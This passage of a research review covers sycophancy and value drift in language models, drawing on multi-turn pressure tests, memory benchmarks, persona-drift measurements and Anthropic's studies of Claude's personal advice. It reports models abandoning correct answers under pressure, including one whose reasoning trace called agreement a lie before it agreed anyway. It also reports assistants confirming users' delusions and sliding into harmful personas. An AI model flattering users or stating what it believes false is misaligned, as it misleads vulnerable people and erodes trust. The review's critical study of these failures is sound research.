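Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, in which an answer mirrors the user's outlook. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten subjects, such as immigration, with and without the student's conversation. The students rated each answer from 1 to 4 for how close it came to their own politics. On average, adding the conversation made no clear difference to the ratings.

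Conversations that revealed the student's politics did affect the models' answers. The researchers had each model guess the student's political views, and the student rated the guess's accuracy. When the guess was very accurate, Claude's answers were about 0.4 points closer to the student's views than when it declined to guess, and GPT-4.1 Mini's were 0.24 points closer. A test that measured only agreement would have missed this, because agreement rose in some models whether or not they knew anything about the student.

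### What a memory profile adds

Many chatbots now store facts about a user and insert them into new conversations, so the large increases with memory profiles may matter more than the effect of one very long chat. But when Jain and colleagues gave the models a profile, they also told them to personalise the answer, which they didn't do with the real conversations. That instruction could have caused much of the increase.

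In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models short descriptions of invented users, including age, job and personality, without telling the models how to use them. On disputes from the same Reddit forum, the descriptions made the answers more emotionally validating and more hedged, but didn't clearly change whether the models held the user responsible. This suggests that the instruction contributed to Jain's results, although the two studies used mostly different models and graded the answers differently.

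The effect of a profile also depended on what the user wanted. Profiles made models more likely to question the user's framing of a problem when the user asked for open-ended personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. Kelley and Riedl report that the added length of the text didn't explain these effects. This doesn't necessarily contradict Jain's results with synthetic conversations, because a profile is a paragraph long and those conversations ran to tens of thousands of tokens.

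A stored memory can affect a model's answer even when the user doesn't press the model. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs open-ended questions with memories that contain false beliefs or extreme opinions. Models adopted the belief, flattered the identity described in the memories, or deferred to a user described in them as an expert. This deference could be a problem in cooperative expert use, since a historian's stored credentials may be accurate while her current theory is wrong. Because ignoring all memories would be a poor remedy, *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when to ignore a memory, limit its influence, update it or use it.

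### Users who keep disagreeing

Other researchers study long conversations by having a simulated user disagree repeatedly. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, tested 17 models in five-turn conversations. In the debates, they told the model to defend a position, and the user then sent the same message four times, beginning "I do not agree with your argument." The message contained no counterargument, so it gave the model no reason to change sides.

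The main measure is the turn of flip, the first turn at which a model abandons the position it should hold. Suppose a model defends biofuels in its first two answers, argues against them in the third, defends them again in the fourth and concedes in the fifth. Its turn of flip is 3, and it has changed sides three times. Some published averages are below 1, with the lowest at 0.72, so they must count the turns before the flip. GPT-4o held its debating position for 4.67 turns on average, but when users' questions assumed a stereotype, it objected for only 1.23 turns.

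*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns and tested newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 played a simulated user who believed something false and could never concede. At each turn, the simulated user read the tested model's last answer, picked one of 24 tactics, most of them fallacies, and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. The conversation ended early only if the tested model collapsed, meaning it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the answers, and a human labeller agreed with 88% of its verdicts.

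| Model | False facts: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

These figures include a few false-fact questions, between 2% and 8%, on which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with.

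Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, which is true of the total number of failures. But the table gives cumulative rates, which can only rise, so it doesn't show that models become more likely to collapse as a conversation grows longer. To show that, the risk would have to rise among conversations that had not yet collapsed. For GPT-5.6 Terra on false facts, the share of those conversations that collapsed in each successive block of five turns was 25%, 27%, 15%, 11% and 17%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from 51% in the first block to 86% in the second. GPT-5.6 Terra could still be weakening without its figures rising, because the conversations that last longest are probably about the facts on which it is firmest.

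In one collapse, a user insisted to DeepSeek that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The model correctly explained that they detect metal, and held that position until turn 12. In its reasoning trace, the working that some models write before they answer, it then described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but its answer agreed with the user without the correction. Across the four models with readable traces, the correct position still appeared in the trace in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined, depending on the model and the type of question. In those cases the model had apparently neither forgotten the answer nor been persuaded.

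This test is closer to adversarial probing than to ordinary long use, even though the simulated user is sincere. The researchers designed that user to keep pushing until the model failed, and the results depend heavily on how well the user argues. When they replaced it with a fixed script, DeepSeek's collapse rate at turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. Real people also push back when they ask for advice, but they can be persuaded, change the subject or end the conversation. An expert may keep disagreeing because the model is wrong, in which case the model should give way.

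In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticise SPINE for cross-examining models almost continuously. Their own simulated users have a practical aim, such as getting help with a complaint about a colleague, and the model answers five times in each conversation. Eight recent models behaved sycophantically in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. These rates don't show how common sycophancy is, because the researchers favoured scenarios that another version of DeepSeek had already failed.

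Of the failures that the grader cited, 94% came after the model's first answer. If failures were spread evenly over five answers, 80% would come after the first, so failures were somewhat more common in later answers, but less so than it first appears. The user's persistence may not matter much, because scenarios where the user pressed repeatedly were hardly more difficult than those where the user accepted correction. However, these scenarios also differed in how much was at stake.

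### Beliefs after debating and reading

A model can also change its position when the user hasn't asked it to agree. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task, and then asked the question again. They count any change of answer as a shift in "stated belief". This report calls that shift value drift when the question concerns the model's priorities. The study involved no human users.

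The largest shifts came when two models debated each other. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases when the other model was told to persuade it by supplying information. The researchers had chosen the unsafe requests because models disagreed on them, which left plenty of room for positions to change. Some of the changes may have been improvements, since Claude's refusals tended to convince the other model that a request was harmful.

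Reading had a smaller effect. The researchers gave six models up to 80,000 words by or about political thinkers, then repeated 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control. Grok 4 changed its answer to 27.2% of the questions and GPT-5 to 13.5%, and the models' answers generally moved towards the politics of what they had read. When the models searched for material themselves and took notes, Grok 4 changed 10.8% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 1.7%. GPT-5's small shift after research makes it unlikely that its larger shift after reading was random variation between answers.

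When models read conservative books, their answers generally shifted more as they read further. With progressive books, the shift tended to appear early or not at all, perhaps because the models' answers already leaned progressive. In the persuasion experiments, models' stated positions changed within the first few rounds, but the actions they chose in practical tasks kept changing as the conversation continued. Testers who ask only for a model's opinions could therefore stop too early and miss later changes in its actions.

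Changing one's mind after reading a book can be reasonable. To test whether the models were responding to arguments on each subject, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to it. This had no consistent effect on the shifts, and they conclude that the general framing of the text mattered more than the specific information. But they selected the sentences by similarity in meaning, which could easily miss a relevant argument made in other words. For example, a chapter on the dangers of central planning might reasonably affect an answer about health care even if the chapter never mentions health care.

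### Conversations that change a model's character

*The Assistant Axis* gives the best evidence on which subjects lead to drift. The researchers recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models while the models played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and found a direction that separates the usual assistant from the other characters. They then used this direction to track each model through conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about therapy and AI self-awareness led to much more drift than those about coding and writing.

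The type of message mattered as well as the subject. Bounded tasks, technical questions, edits and practical instructions kept a model in its usual character. Emotional disclosures, demands that it reflect on its own nature, and some requests to write in a particular voice moved it away from that character. A novelist who asks for a rougher, more ironic narrator could therefore cause some drift in the course of ordinary work.

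The drift seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on how long the conversation is. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. In one example, the researchers got Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information, then asked it ordinary how-to questions. Its internal activity gradually returned to the assistant's normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts. Many practical tasks in a long session may therefore partly reverse the drift.

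The models' drift from their usual character was sometimes dangerous. In one simulated conversation, Qwen went from cautious remarks about AI consciousness to telling an increasingly deluded user that he was a pioneer. Leaving the usual character isn't a failure in itself, since a model can play an angel as well as a demon. The tested models were well behind the leading ones of their time and did no extended reasoning, so current assistants may drift less.

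### Four explanations and how to test them

Suppose the facts may have changed during the sixty turns before the site manager's model switched from advising a delay to advising him to keep to the schedule. The transcript alone may not show why it switched. A researcher can find out by editing the earlier turns, asking the final question again and seeing whether the advice changes.

| Possible explanation | What may have happened | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
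|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of earlier turns | the model has agreed with him many times and continues the pattern | make its earlier answers blunter and leave his messages alone | it advises delay again |
| Inference about the user | it has inferred that he cares most about the deadline | remove the remarks that reveal this | it advises delay again |
| Weakening of initial instructions | an opening instruction to put safety first has lost influence | repeat the instruction just before the question | it advises delay again |
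| Reasonable updating | he mentioned that new guard rails are in place | state the new facts in a fresh session | it still advises keeping to the schedule |

Each version needs many runs. Suppose the model advises delay in 90% of runs at the start but only 30% after sixty turns. If repeating the safety instruction raises that 30% to 40%, and making the earlier answers blunter raises it to 75%, the model's imitation of its earlier answers is probably the larger cause of the drop. The two effects may overlap, so the gains needn't add up to the 60 points lost.

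The tests also need controls. Repeating a safety instruction might make a model more cautious even in a short conversation, so the researcher should test that separately. If the model gives the same advice in a fresh session, it has responded to the new facts, but perhaps too strongly. A safety engineer would have to judge whether guard rails justify keeping to the schedule, which is one reason to study drift with experts.

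Existing experiments already narrow down the possible explanations in some cases. Jain's synthetic conversations contained no facts about the student and nothing relevant to the dispute, so neither inference about the user nor reasonable updating can explain why they increased agreement. Imitation or some effect of length itself could. The political answers suggest inference about the user instead, because they moved towards a student's views only when the model could work out what those views were.

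The evidence that instructions lose influence as a conversation grows is weaker. *The Assistant Axis* cites earlier work in which models strayed within a few turns from a character assigned by the system prompt, as their attention to the prompt declined. That can't explain the drift in the paper's own conversations, because the tested models had no system prompt. A model's training could still lose influence in a similar way, but repeating an instruction wouldn't test that.

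Pulipaka and colleagues included scenarios in which the user presented good new evidence. All eight models revised their positions whenever they should have, with either of two system prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, the most common failure was giving in when the user insisted without offering new evidence. A benchmark that counts every change of answer as sycophancy would penalize justified revision along with giving in, and training against it might produce a model that can't be corrected.

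Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, proposes that a model's guesses about what the user really wants stay in the conversation as part of its answers and shape its later ones, so the user's latest message gradually counts for less. In Yao's example, an exhausted office worker repeatedly says he doesn't want to write a report that night. The model has already inferred that he is afraid of losing his job, so it treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report.

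Yao ran no experiment, so this remains a hypothesis. *The Assistant Axis* provides some evidence against it, because the latest message strongly predicted the model's character. But those conversations were short, and the study didn't measure how well models follow a user's wishes. A direct test would be to delete the model's guesses from its earlier answers and keep everything the worker wrote. If the model then accepted his refusal, its own guesses had probably influenced it more than his words.

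## Sycophancy in requests for personal advice

Much of the evidence about how models respond to pressure comes from simulated users whom researchers told to keep arguing. Real people also argue with chatbots, often about their own lives, and Anthropic has measured how Claude responds to these ordinary users. A woman asking whether to leave her boyfriend knows him better than any expert could, but she is badly placed to judge Claude's advice, and Claude hears only her side.

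Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and a classifier identified roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what they personally should do, such as whether to take a job. Requests for facts or general opinions didn't count. Three-quarters of the 38,000 concerned health, careers, relationships or money.

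Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. Telling someone that her partner is "definitely gaslighting" her, based only on her account, would count as sycophantic. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. To protect privacy, the researchers checked only a small number of its verdicts by hand, on conversations that users had agreed to share. The spirituality figure may be especially unreliable, since it is hard to judge how much agreement a claim about a religious calling warrants.

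Relationships made up 12% of the requests but about a third of the sycophantic conversations (12% × 25% = 3 of the 9 percentage points). Sycophantic guidance appeared in about 0.5% of all conversations (6% × 9%), or one in 190. This figure excludes any flattery about essays, code or business plans.

### When users push back

Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

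The user criticises Claude's first assessment, or adds many details that all favour her side, because she wants good advice and thinks Claude has misjudged the situation. A red team looking for dangerous content would have no reason to send such messages, but they still put pressure on Claude to change its answer. She may also be right, and if she adds that her boyfriend has lied to her before, Claude should probably take that into account.

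Anthropic thinks that pressure makes Claude more sycophantic because Claude is trained to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it hard to stay neutral when it has heard only one side. That is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. They describe whole conversations, so they don't show whether the pushback or the sycophancy came first. A user might push back, for example, by asking for an honest reply after getting a gushing one. A painful breakup might also make a user more argumentative and Claude more consoling, and a long conversation leaves more room for both pushback and sycophancy. Part of the difference may come from the grader's instructions, which count it as sycophancy when Claude gives up its position after being challenged. That can happen only in conversations with pushback.

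The comparison could also understate the effect of pressure. Users have little reason to push back when Claude agrees with them immediately, so the group without pushback includes conversations where Claude was sycophantic from the start. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes early results from Oxford researchers that give this some support. In a separate sample of about 250,000 Claude conversations, users' pushback tended to occur together with refusal or disagreement by Claude, so many of the users who pushed back may have started with a fairly frank answer. But this is also a correlation, and it doesn't show which came first either.

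SPINE and similar experiments show that pressure from a simulated user can make a model give way. To measure how much pressure matters in real requests for advice, researchers could cut each conversation just before the user objects, then have the model answer the user's actual objection in some runs and a neutral follow-up, such as "What should I do next?", in others. The difference between the two sycophancy rates would be the effect of the objection.

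Whatever its effect, pressure can't account for most of the sycophancy in the study. If about 16% of guidance conversations included pushback, then

- conversations with pushback contribute 0.16 × 18% ≈ 2.9 percentage points
- conversations without it contribute 0.84 × 9% ≈ 7.6 points

So nearly three-quarters of the sycophantic conversations contained no pushback. (The total is 10.5%, not the published 9%, perhaps because the 15% is an average over domains of very different sizes.)

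More frequent pushback also doesn't explain why relationship advice was so sycophantic. Pushback was six percentage points more common in these conversations and raised the chance of sycophancy by nine points, so the extra pushback would add only 0.06 × 9 ≈ 0.5 points. The relationship rate was 16 points above the overall rate. Unless pushback has a much larger effect in relationship conversations, something else about them must matter more, most likely that the other person isn't there to give their side. In the sycophantic conversations, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

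### Testing a new model on an old model's failures

Anthropic used what it had learned to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It identified the ways people push back and wrote synthetic relationship scenarios based on them. Claude then produced two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the answers followed Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave.

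To see whether the new models had improved, the researchers ran what they call a stress test:

1. They used a privacy-preserving tool to find real guidance conversations in which an earlier Claude model had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.
2. They gave part of each conversation to the new model as its prefix, so that the new model read the old model's sycophantic answers as its own.
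3. The new model wrote the next answer.
4. A grader judged whether that answer was sycophantic.

The test is deliberately hard, because models try to stay consistent with what they have already said. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance, and it was also less sycophantic across guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed its answer back and forth under pushback. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

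The stress test's rate doesn't measure how common sycophancy is overall, because every conversation in the test had already gone wrong and came from the minority of users who send feedback. Halving the 25% to conclude that Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in about one in eight relationship conversations would therefore be a mistake.

Choosing conversations this way can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. A test built from the first model's failures would make the second look far better, even though both are sycophantic equally often. Some of Opus 4.7's gain could come from this effect, depending on how many of the conversations came from Opus 4.6. Grading a fresh random sample of Opus 4.7's own conversations would show whether sycophancy had become less common. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the change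 was due to the new training data, since many other things changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### What system cards report

Other tests of Opus 4.7 were less encouraging. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a news report on the model's system card, Anthropic's expert red-teamers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback", the behaviour that the new training data targeted. In Petri, the automated audit, the model's sycophancy score was similar to those of earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

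These results are compatible. A model that gives way half as often will still do so sometimes, and a persistent expert will find those cases. Petri's score combines how often a behaviour occurs with how bad it is, over a wide range of situations, so it might barely change even if the model had improved a lot at one kind of conversation. A reader who saw only one of the three results would have formed quite a different opinion of the model.

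Claude Sonnet 5 followed in June. Anthropic reported that its sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but that it gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging or moralising. A developer could reduce measured sycophancy by making a model's replies more discouraging, which would be bad for a user whose plan is sound.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. In an audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations, the model was less sycophantic than previous ones. However, the audit defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". Giving in to a user who insists is arguably prompted, so the score may miss some of the behaviour the guidance study found. Anthropic also lists very long conversations among the audit's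 blind spots.

The card doesn't report a repeat of the guidance stress test, so it doesn't show whether the improvement in Opus 4.7 lasted. In the card's test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. But the increase came from instructions in the system prompt, so it is weak evidence of how the model treats a user who is upset about her boyfriend.

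### When users hand over their judgement

Flattering advice matters mostly because of how it affects what people believe and do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that ordinary consumers had on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. A conversation has disempowerment *potential* if it could lead to any of these.

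A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those where the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate | Most common mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | sycophantic validation |
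| Value judgement | the user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | verdicts on people's character |
| Action | the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | complete scripts, such as messages to send |

Only the definition of severe reality distortion describes something Claude does. The other two definitions describe what the user does, so they are weaker evidence about Claude's expressed values, although Claude could have sent the question back to the user instead of answering it. Relationships had the second-highest rate of sycophancy in the guidance study, after spirituality, and were the worst topic here. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development.

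The severe rates are low, but at the rate for reality distortion, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. The rates are also less certain than they look. More than 95% of the grader's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but this measure counts a "severe" rating as agreeing with a "moderate" one. If the grader had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases of reality distortion as severe, those would make up about half of the cases it rated severe.

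The researchers never read the conversations themselves, only a model's summaries of groups of similar conversations. In some summaries, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude told them this was "CONFIRMED". In others, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and said how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that summaries from this tool sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate problems. The summaries are therefore better evidence that such conversations happen than of exactly how they went.

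In these conversations, users asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", rarely pushed back on the answer, and returned for more advice. In cases of reality distortion, a user usually voiced a suspicion, Claude validated it, and the user then made a larger claim based on it. Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated" but are voluntarily giving up their judgement, and that Claude goes along with this. If so, some of the most harmful conversations are also among the most agreeable, and a test of whether a model holds its position when users disagree would miss them.

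It also means many of these cases aren't clearly steering, since someone who asks for a breakup message and sends it has chosen, at least broadly, what to do. The clearest exceptions are users who sent a message Claude had drafted and then told Claude "it wasn't me", or that they should have followed their own intuition.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern reversed when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral verdicts or scripts. This reversal is less informative than it seems, because the researchers identified such cases partly by users' expressions of regret. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs, and so had no reason for regret, still rated the conversations well.

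A developer who trained on these ratings would risk repeating what happened with GPT-4o. But Anthropic's own training signal didn't favour disempowering answers as much as users did. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one 32 times, and a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model wouldn't have made the problem much worse, but wouldn't have fixed it.

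In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even though Anthropic says sycophancy declined from one generation of models to the next. Newer models may have attracted more vulnerable users, or people may have become more willing to confide in them. The data can't show whether the increase came from these changes among users or from a change in the models.

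The study's main limitation is that it measures the potential for harm and doesn't show that anyone's mind changed. A user who asks whether her boss is a narcissist may believe Claude's answer or soon forget it. The researchers found signs that users had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had taken an action they regretted in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

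### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Researchers have to assign sycophantic advice at random to find out what it does to people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, from May 2026, reports five experiments with 3,075 ordinary American adults recruited through Prolific. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was instructed to affirm the user's views. For the neutral version, a second step removed any validating language from the answers.

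In the longest experiment, 1,364 people either had no AI or talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks. They discussed situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. The gap between these two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral chatbot (d = 0.19).

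People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, at 5.51 points out of seven compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). They didn't spend noticeably less time with other people, feel less understood by them or become less intellectually humble. The researchers suggest that people were comparing their friends with the chatbot. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic chatbot the difference was 0.13. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how understood people felt. They tested one rival explanation, that flattery makes people blame the others involved in a conflict, and found no such effect after a single conversation.

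These effects are small, and ordinary use might produce smaller ones. The researchers instructed their chatbot to affirm people every time, on topics chosen because affirmation could do harm, whereas Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations. But ordinary use might also produce larger effects, because the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions and some people have been confiding in an AI for much longer than the study's three weeks.

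In the last experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the five-week classroom study by Nixon and colleagues, students rated the supportive AI less helpful than the one that questioned them. The students had a problem to solve together, and praise didn't help them solve it. Someone describing a quarrel with her sister may want to be understood at least as much as she wants advice, and she can get that from a chatbot that gives poor advice.

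## Values that Claude expresses in everyday tasks

Anthropic's guidance study looked for sycophancy, a failing chosen in advance. Finding out what else a model prioritizes takes a method that doesn't start with a list of what to look for. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) had Claude read real conversations and name whatever values it found in the assistant's answers. The conversations came from ordinary Claude.ai users, and the study didn't separate out experts on the topics they asked about.

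### How the researchers extracted 3,307 values

The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how much judgement each required on a four-level scale. "What's the capital of France?" belongs on the lowest level, planning two weeks in Italy on the third, and "Should I become a vegetarian?" on the fourth. The researchers kept only the 308,210 conversations (44%) in the top two levels.

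Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled each value in Claude's answers with one to four words. Huang and colleagues count as a value any consideration about what matters, rather than what is true, that guides an answer, even if Claude doesn't mention it. Suppose a user complains that his job isn't the one he was hired for. If Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency", and if it suggests using the job to learn new skills, "professional growth". To protect users' privacy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled their values only when they had stated them outright.

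Many of the labels describe little more than competence. In one example, from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a user wanted shorter titles for products such as a plastic mousse cup. The filter classed this as subjective, and the labels were helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. The most common values in the Claude sample were similar: helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%).

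Six reviewers checked Claude's labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and accepted 98.8% of the labels describing Claude's values. The reviewers were told to think of their own labels too, but they could see Claude's, and the researchers didn't measure how often two reviewers agreed. The check shows that the labels were reasonable, but not that another reader would have picked the same ones.

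Finally, a program grouped labels with similar meanings into 266 clusters, then 26, then five, and the researchers corrected the clusters' names by hand. Practical values made up 31.4% of all labels, epistemic values (those about knowledge) 22.2%, social values 21.4%, protective values 13.9% and personal values 11.1%. A few rare labels, such as "dominance" and "amorality", were the opposite of what Anthropic had trained for. They probably came from jailbreaks, so the researchers also found some of what red teams look for in everyday traffic.

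### Historical accuracy and other specialised values

Three-quarters of the values each appeared less than 0.04% of the time, and many were tied to one kind of task. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" when users asked about controversial historical events. Huang and colleagues measured these links with a residual:

residual = (observed count − count expected if value and task were unrelated) ÷ typical size of chance variation

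The residual for historical accuracy and controversial events was 24.55, where anything above 4.33 was statistically significant. The residual measures how unlikely the link is to be due to chance, so a modest link can produce a large residual if the sample is large. Suppose 3,000 of 300,000 conversations concern controversial events and 1% of all conversations show historical accuracy. Chance alone would produce about 30 conversations with both. If there were 163, the residual would be about 24.5, even though historical accuracy would appear in only 5.4% of the conversations about controversial events.

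A value label also doesn't show whose value was expressed. When Claude writes a prayer for someone, "religious devotion" guides the text, but Saffron Huang and colleagues doubt that it should count as Claude's own value. Huang, who led the study, told VentureBeat that "expertise" was the top value when Claude wrote marketing for the beauty industry, but that may reflect how such adverts usually sound rather than what Claude values.

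### Whether resistance shows a model's deepest values

The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify how the assistant responded to the values each user expressed.

| Response to the user's values | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Strong support: builds on them enthusiastically | 28.2% |
| Mild support: works within them | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgement | 9.6% |
| Reframing: respects the concern but adds another perspective | 6.6% |
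| Mild resistance: subtly introduces other values | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance: opposes them or refuses the request | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

*Values in the wild*, Anthropic's summary of the study, suggests that the 3.0% might show Claude's "deepest, most immovable values", much as a hard situation can force a person to take a stand. This is the best argument for treating behavior under pressure as evidence about values. A model that gives weight to privacy and a model that goes along with whoever is using it will both support a user who says she cares about privacy, so nobody could tell them apart from that exchange. If a man asks for help reading his girlfriend's messages, only the first will object. Because Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, an objection shows that something outranked helpfulness. Claude was also more likely to state its values openly when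 it resisted or reframed, which gives researchers more to read.

The data support a narrower conclusion. The classifier was instructed to count any refusal as strong resistance, and most of these conversations involved requests likely to break Anthropic's usage policy, such as for hacking techniques, so "harm prevention" and "ethical boundaries" turned up there, as we would expect. Claude may well rank these values above helpfulness when someone wants to break into a computer, but we can't infer from this how it weighs kindness against frankness when someone shows it a bad poem. "Immovable" is also too strong, since the same sample contained probable jailbreaks.

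How often a model resists users also depends heavily on what they ask for. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5% of its conversations, about three times the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't necessarily make Opus more principled, because its users brought it a different mix of work. In creative writing, Opus resisted in only 7.9% of conversations, compared with 9.4% in the main sample, and in software development it never strongly resisted.

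The alternative is to learn a model's priorities from what it does when no one is pressuring it. Supportive responses were about eight times as common as resistance, and they show that Claude's default was to do the job well on the user's terms. For someone deciding whether to trust Claude's opinion of her novel, that default matters more than how Claude treats hackers. But we can't distinguish the two models in the privacy example by their supportive responses alone.

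Reframing may be more useful than either. It was most common when users asked for psychological or interpersonal advice, where a model rarely has grounds to refuse. If Claude brings up something the user left out, it shows a priority of its own in an ordinary conversation. The addition could also come from a habit of moralising, so someone would have to judge whether it was worth making.

### Courtesy, agreement and sycophancy

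Strong support for a user's values is a poor measure of sycophancy. Suppose a woman says she believes in honesty and asks for help with a letter telling her sister what she thinks of her sister's husband. Claude might help her phrase it honestly simply because she asked. It might consider the situation and conclude that she is right to speak. Or it might praise her honesty even though the letter is mostly spite. All three answers could count as strong support, but only the last is sycophantic.

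The classifier also tended to overuse "strong support" when users asked for persuasive writing, such as social media posts. In these tasks, Claude was supposed to express the user's values as forcefully as it could, so the label is better evidence of what the user asked for than of whether Claude agreed.

Huang and colleagues looked at mirroring, where the same value appears on both sides of a conversation. It occurred in 20.1% of conversations where Claude supported the user's values, 15.3% where it reframed them, and only 1.2% where it strongly resisted them. Some mirroring would happen even if users' values had no effect. For example, Claude expressed professionalism in 22.9% of all subjective conversations, but the rate was about three times as high, at 69.1%, when the user expressed it too. Some mirroring is appropriate, such as when a user wants a professional cover letter, but Anthropic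 acknowledges that it can't tell these cases from "pure sycophancy".

It would help to apply the Herbert scholar's check here by showing Claude the same letter again, but with the user saying she values family peace above all. The published data can't show whether Claude's verdict would change to match her values, because the privacy rules let the researchers see only totals for groups of conversations.

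### Forcing a choice between two values

Testers can create a conflict between values without asking for anything forbidden. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 questions that set pairs of the 3,307 values against each other. In one, the user asks whether an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the poor areas less. Claude Opus 4 argued for fairer prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

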